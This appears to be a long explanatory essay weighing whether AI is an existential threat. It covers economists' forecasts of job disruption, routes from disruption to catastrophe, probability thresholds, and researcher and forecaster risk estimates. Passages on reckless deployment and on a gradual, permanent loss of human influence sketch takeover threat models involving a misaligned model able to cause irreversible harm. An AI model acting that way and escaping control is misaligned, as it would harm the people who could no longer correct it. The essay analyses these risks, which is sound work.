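The Danish finding is evidence against blaming AI, since companies that don't use AI shouldn't be replacing workers with it. But AI could still lead these companies to hire fewer juniors if they expect to need fewer soon, or if their customers have begun to do the work themselves with AI. Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed to AI. The economist Torsten Slok compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

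The disruption in all these studies is far smaller than the Great Depression. If AI caused the whole American gap, it would be damaging the start of many careers and might leave companies short of experienced staff in ten years, but it would not threaten the survival of the economy, let alone humanity.

### What economists forecast

Present figures can't show what more capable systems would do, so Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast it. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, both overall and on the assumption that AI reaches one of three levels by 2030:

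- *Slow progress*: AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate progress*: it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *Rapid progress*: it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They did not expect even rapid progress to change the economy beyond recognition. In that case, their median forecast for 2050 was annual growth of 3.5%, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast, and they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work, down from about 62% in early 2026.

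AI would account for most of that fall. Even with slow AI progress, the economists expected participation to drop to 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 percentage points amount to about 11 million of today's 270 million American adults, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. They describe changes on this scale as large but not unprecedented.

Karger's team combined the same economists' individual forecasts for the rapid case and found about a 14% chance of a much worse outcome, with participation below 45% in 2050. With today's population, that would mean at least 46 million fewer people in the labour force than now. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives roughly a 2% chance that progress is rapid and participation falls that low.

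Labor force participation below 45% would be unlike anything in modern American history, but a country can function at that level. Jordan and Iran already have lower rates, largely because few women there have paid jobs. But most families in those countries still live on a relative's wage. A large fall caused by AI could leave many households with no wage, so the outcome would depend on whether they had another source of income.

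These forecasts deserve only moderate weight. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and few took part. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those who didn't, although adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results. The survey also ended in February 2026, before most of the year's advances. By November, models could finish a well-defined task lasting a working week about half the time, which is not far from what the moderate case describes for programming.

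People who think AI is moving faster than the economists assumed might therefore raise the 14%. Faster progress alone wouldn't change the forecasts much, because participants disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Their most common reason for expecting modest effects was that companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electricity.

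In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists listed war, social collapse and existential risks from AI among the things that might reduce growth. They saw these as dangers that could accompany rapid progress, and did not suggest that unemployment by itself would end civilisation.

#### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". According to *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), they said that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks including large-scale job losses and opportunities including much higher living standards. So they called on economists, policymakers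 and technology leaders to act now to understand the change and steer it.

The signatories included people who usually disagree. Daron Acemoglu has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped to organise the statement, has found many of Acemoglu's projections puzzling. They agreed that the future is very uncertain, and Anton Korinek, another organiser, said that it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

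This should reduce confidence in the survey's medians, since the profession that produced them says it can't predict far ahead. But it doesn't support the claim that humanity is in danger. The statement doesn't mention extinction or a permanent loss of control, and someone who expected only a painful decade could have signed it. Uncertainty about the size of a slump is also different from uncertainty about whether people could recover from one, and history is much more informative about recovery.

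### Disruption that leads to something worse

A risk factor is something that isn't an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely. Economic disruption could be one even if every slump, taken alone, is survivable. The extra risk is

P(D) × [P(X | D) − P(X | no D)],

where D is severe disruption and X is an existential catastrophe. The bracket is the difference that disruption makes. With invented numbers, suppose that severe disruption has a 20% chance of happening and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1.5%. It then adds 0.2 × 1% = 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. If the chance of catastrophe would be 1.5% either way, disruption adds nothing, however many people it impoverishes.

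#### War

Economic disruption can contribute to a catastrophe, as it did in Germany in the 1930s. The Nazi Party won under 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, when around six million Germans were out of work. The war that Germany started in 1939 killed at least 70 million people, about 3% of the world's population. Historians also give other causes for the Nazis' rise, and the United States and Britain went through the same depression and remained democracies. The depression made the disaster more likely, but the disaster also required resentful voters, weak institutions and leaders who wanted war.

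The Soviet collapse is evidence that economic disruption alone is not an existential threat. A state with more than 25,000 nuclear warheads broke up, and Russia, its largest successor, lost over two-fifths of its output, but no nuclear war followed. American money helped secure the weapons, and the new Russian government wanted good relations with the West. These conditions might not recur if AI disrupted every major power at once and each blamed the others.

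Even if economic disruption led to a world war, the war alone would not be an existential catastrophe. Humanity survived the Second World War, and the world had more people in 1950 than in 1940. An existential catastrophe would also require weapons able to kill nearly everyone or ruin civilisation for good, a decision to use them, and a failure to recover afterwards. RAND's researchers thought it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction. Economic disruption would therefore be the first of several steps, and most of the danger would come from later steps that have nothing to do with employment.

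#### Reckless deployment

Disruption might also make people less careful with AI. In Citrini Research's scenario, the companies that AI threatens most become its most eager customers, because they can't risk waiting. A government with falling tax revenue and angry voters might hesitate to restrict the one industry still growing. If a safety test delayed a new model by six months, both the companies and the government would have reasons to skip the test.

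This case also requires a model that is both misaligned and able to do irreversible harm. Haste with such a model could remove the last opportunity to notice the problem, whereas haste with any other model would cause ordinary failures, such as faulty software and bad medical advice. Disruption therefore raises the risk of a takeover only to the extent that the risk already exists.

Economic disruption could also lower the existential risk. People who lose their jobs may demand that governments slow AI down, as Jedlička expects. In the scenario for 2028, protesters blockade the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. A recession could also leave investors less willing to pay for the next generation of models, although Citrini Research argues that companies would keep buying AI to save on wages. Which effect would be stronger may depend on timing, since voters can restrict an industry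 more easily before their government relies on it for revenue.

#### A loss of influence that never ends

Disruption could also be an existential threat without causing a disaster, if it began the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Whether there was a slump would then hardly matter, since output could grow every year while people permanently lost their bargaining power.

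Economic disruption would become an existential threat only if three further conditions were met. First, AI and robots would replace nearly all human work, not only office jobs. Second, people who lost their economic power would no longer be able to protect themselves through votes and laws. Third, the people or systems in control would be able to stop any later attempt to reverse the change. Without the third condition, the result might be a long and unjust period like the Engels' pause, which future generations could end.

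The economists' forecasts are far from a prediction of mass unemployment. In their rapid case, they expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, up from about 71% in 2023. Their share last reached that level in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Wealth later became more evenly spread, so such concentration isn't irreversible in itself. But in the 1940s employers and the army needed nearly every able-bodied adult, and full automation would remove that need.

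### Indicators

The unemployment rate would be a poor warning sign of economic disruption, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If 600 out of 1,000 adults have jobs and 25 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 4%. If 100 of those workers then lose their jobs to AI and give up looking, the rate rises only to 4.8%, although a sixth of the jobs have gone. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs is a better measure, since retirement hardly affects it. The shrinking American labour force of 2026 would be worrying if that share were also falling, but less so if the cause were ageing or lower immigration.

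Labour's share of income bears more directly on influence. Citrini Research estimates that it fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, a decline that began long before language models. In its scenario, the share falls another 10 percentage points in four years, about sixteen times as fast. According to Lichtenberg, analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February 2026 that profits were gaining on wages. A slow decline would continue the existing trend, but a fall of a point or more every year, while output and AI use both grew, would be hard to explain without automation.

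If economic disruption were making war or recklessness more likely, the signs would appear mainly in politics. They would include parties that reject elections gaining support in the regions with the most job losses, governments blaming foreign rivals for unemployment, regulators waiving safety tests to protect jobs or revenue, and laboratories shortening their tests when sales fall. If governments instead responded to the same job losses with retraining, income support and stricter rules for AI, disruption would be adding little to the risk. Economists in the survey favoured support for retraining by 72% to 20%, but gave it only a 10% chance of being adopted.

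Whether people could still reverse course is the hardest thing to measure, but one could watch what happens when they try. A legislature might tax AI companies against their wishes, a union might win a strike over automation, or a tax office might take back work from a model and find that its staff can still do it. Successes like these would be evidence that people had kept some control, even in a deep recession, while repeated failures would be a bad sign even if unemployment stayed at 4%.

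## How probable a catastrophe must be to count as a threat

The word "threat" has no standard minimum probability. Two people who agree on what an existential catastrophe is, and on what researchers have learned about current models, can therefore disagree about whether a 1% chance of catastrophe makes AI a threat. People also quote very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, often without saying which outcome, period or kind of system they mean.

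### Where to draw the line

Under the loosest rule, any chance above zero makes something a threat. Axios came close to using this rule in September 2026 when it reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity within a decade. But nobody can show that a chance is exactly zero, so the rule excludes nothing. Asteroids, for example, would qualify. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of possible causes, *Extinction of the human species*, cites a 1 in 120,000 chance that one more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century, and people might well survive the impact.

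A stricter rule compares the danger with the natural background risk, the chance that an asteroid, a volcano or some other event not caused by humans will wipe us out. Humanity's long survival suggests an upper limit on that chance. At 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the annual chance below 1 in 870,000. This limit is equivalent to about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. Baum cautions that the record may mislead, because modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not.

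A danger above this background may still not be worth much effort to prevent. A more practical test is whether it is likely enough to justify expensive action. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally make reducing the risk mandatory. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

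The people who decide whether to deploy a system may also have a different threshold from the other people it could kill. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of killing everyone. Some mountaineers accept a similar risk of death for a much smaller reward, but the person deploying the system would also impose that risk on eight billion others, who would get nothing in return.

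### What 1% and 0.01% mean in deaths

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people within ten years. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million, more than the lowest estimates of deaths in the Second World War. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected number is 800,000, or 80,000 a year, far fewer than die on the roads each year. In both cases AI would most probably kill nobody and would otherwise kill everyone, so the actual number of deaths would be nowhere near the expected number.

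To apply the rule about costly action, suppose that safety measures costing $1 trillion would halve the risk. If the risk is 1%, the measures would prevent 40 million expected deaths at $25,000 each. If it is 0.01%, they would prevent 400,000 at $2.5 million each. The table is based on the assumption that the world would pay up to $1 million to prevent one expected death.

| Threshold | 0.01% over ten years | 1% over ten years |
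|---|---|---|
| Any chance above zero | A threat | A threat |
| Above the natural background, at most about 0.001% over ten years | A threat, about 9 times the background | A threat, about 870 times the background |
| Worth $1 trillion to halve | Not a threat | A threat |
| "Intolerable": 10% over five years | Not a threat | Not a threat |

Whether a 0.01% chance counts as a threat depends on the invented limit of $1 million per prevented death. American regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than $10 million, and at that value the measures would be worth buying in both cases. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Someone who judges a catastrophe by the expected value of the whole future would act on much smaller chances, and might treat almost any chance as a threat.

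### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

The 5% figure often quoted in the press comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others. Researchers given one version of the question were asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. This version set no deadline. It also combined extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expected people to live comfortably but without influence could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

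Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, surveyed before the event began, gave a median answer of about 50% to an adapted version of the same question. People who attend an event on AI risk are presumably more worried than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered answers through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 experts and 80 superforecasters who took part discussed the questions in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Because the institute could not score forecasts for 2100 until then, it rewarded participants partly for predicting other participants' answers. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

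Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, gives these median chances of extinction caused by AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. The superforecasters' figure for AI was less than 0.5%. Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters apparently thought that even a probability that low justified some spending.

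The two sides still disagreed after discussion. In a follow-up in the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

All these studies are now dated. The tournament's forecasters made their last revisions a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers answered when the best models were still chatbots. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. They estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses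 the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians were 1% and 10%.

Nine-tenths of humanity could survive such a catastrophe, so this 10% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought AI was about a sixth as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as to cause a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio applied to the 2026 experts, their 10% would imply a little under a 2% chance of extinction. That is only a rough guide, since it applies one group's ratio to another group's forecast. Neither survey question covers people losing control of their future without mass deaths, so the total existential risk could be higher.

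Of the 10% estimates from September 2026, the best documented is Hubinger's, which covers the next decade. He was speaking for himself, not Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Coxon's resignation post, which claims that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but the quoted passage gives no number. Hubinger's figure is much more alarming than 10% over a century, because a 10% chance in every decade would add up to about 65% over a hundred years.

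### The answers of 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question the researchers had answered, word for word. Each model was asked five times, without web access. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of their answers, the models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

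The models' agreement counts for less than agreement among 241 experts would, because the models learned from much of the same text. That text probably included the 2023 survey and many articles quoting 10%. Ord's estimate for AI in *The Precipice* was also 1 in 10. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Developers also influence such answers when they train a model to behave as they want. To the extent that the models are repeating the same sources, their agreement is no evidence that those sources are right.

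Kauk also concludes that the answers are not independent judgements, though he points to one pattern that averaging human opinion does not obviously explain. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or different training text. Researchers could learn more by training a model on text without any published estimates and checking whether it still answered 10%.

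### Estimates for future AI and for current models

Nearly all these numbers are about AI that does not exist yet. The 2023 survey asked about "future AI advances", and Hubinger was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge when AI builds better versions of itself. In the same discussion he wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Manx Radio reported. Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, makes a similar distinction in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman.

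There is nothing inconsistent about this. Suppose someone believes that:

- current models have a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe;
- there is an 80% chance that people will build far more capable systems this century;
- if they do, there is a 12.5% chance that those systems will cause one.

The later systems contribute 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%, and the total for the century is about 10.01%. Current models account for only about a thousandth of that total, so a reader who takes this person's "10% risk from AI" to refer to today's chatbots has misunderstood the estimate. The tournament's experts gave similar answers in 2022, when their figure for 2100 was 150 times their figure for 2030.

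Estimates for current models are harder to compare with a threshold because they are usually expressed in words. Anthropic rates the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", which could mean 1% or 0.001%. In the worked example, a smaller difference than that determined whether $1 trillion was worth spending.

The two risks are linked because current models help build their successors. If a model from 2026 wrote much of the code for a system that caused a catastrophe in 2032, people could reasonably disagree about which of the two was the threat. Low risk today is also a poor reason to postpone precautions that take years to prepare.

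### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many critics think these percentages are guesses that look like measurements. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 10% of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to compare it with the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that even people who know AI systems well have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence. According to Axios, when people at AI laboratories say 10%, they can mean that they are enormously uncertain.

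Even humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk is right. Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade, another gives it 0.1%, and we trust them equally. The first person then gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99.9%, so if humanity is still here in ten years, our confidence in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

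The answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Wording also affects experts' answers. In the 2023 survey, their median dates for AI that could do every task better than people and for the full automation of labour were more than 69 years apart, although the two sound much alike. People whose answers change that much with the wording probably did not have firm estimates to begin with.

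The usual reply is that governments and companies have to decide anyway. In the example above, halving the risk for $1 trillion is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.025%. A government that refuses to contribute because nobody knows the probability is acting as if the risk were below 0.025%, or as if the measures would not work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that no objective probability of doom is available, but argues that subjective estimates still matter for setting priorities.

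The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses expected value to assess the risk, though he says he does not know how worried to be. He joined the advisory panel of an institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

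This is a good answer to people who want to wait for a reliable number, but the available numbers are still unreliable. Gowers's 0.1% is an assumption about what mathematicians might achieve, and it needs evidence as much as the estimate of the risk does. Otherwise anyone could justify any project by multiplying a tiny invented probability by eight billion lives. A decision is safer if it makes sense across a wide range of probabilities. Keeping dangerous tests off the internet is easy enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is only 0.01%, while halting all AI development for decades would require much more confidence that the risk is large.

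### Forecasters' record on AI

Forecasts about AI's abilities, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be checked within a few years. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

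This gives little reason to trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction, because predicting how well a model will do in an examination is a different skill from predicting whether people could control a superhuman model. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did better were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

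Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research, so forecasters have not always been too cautious. Three-quarters of those forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to match people at most work would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. People who are very worried about AI can therefore judge its near-term progress well, although many of these forecasters worked in the field and had reason to follow it closely.

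In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts predicted the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. By November, METR had found that recent models could finish tasks lasting about a working week in half their attempts. METR used a lower success rate and a newer set of tasks, so its results don't prove that the forecast was too low, but they suggest that the experts again expected too little.

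More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.
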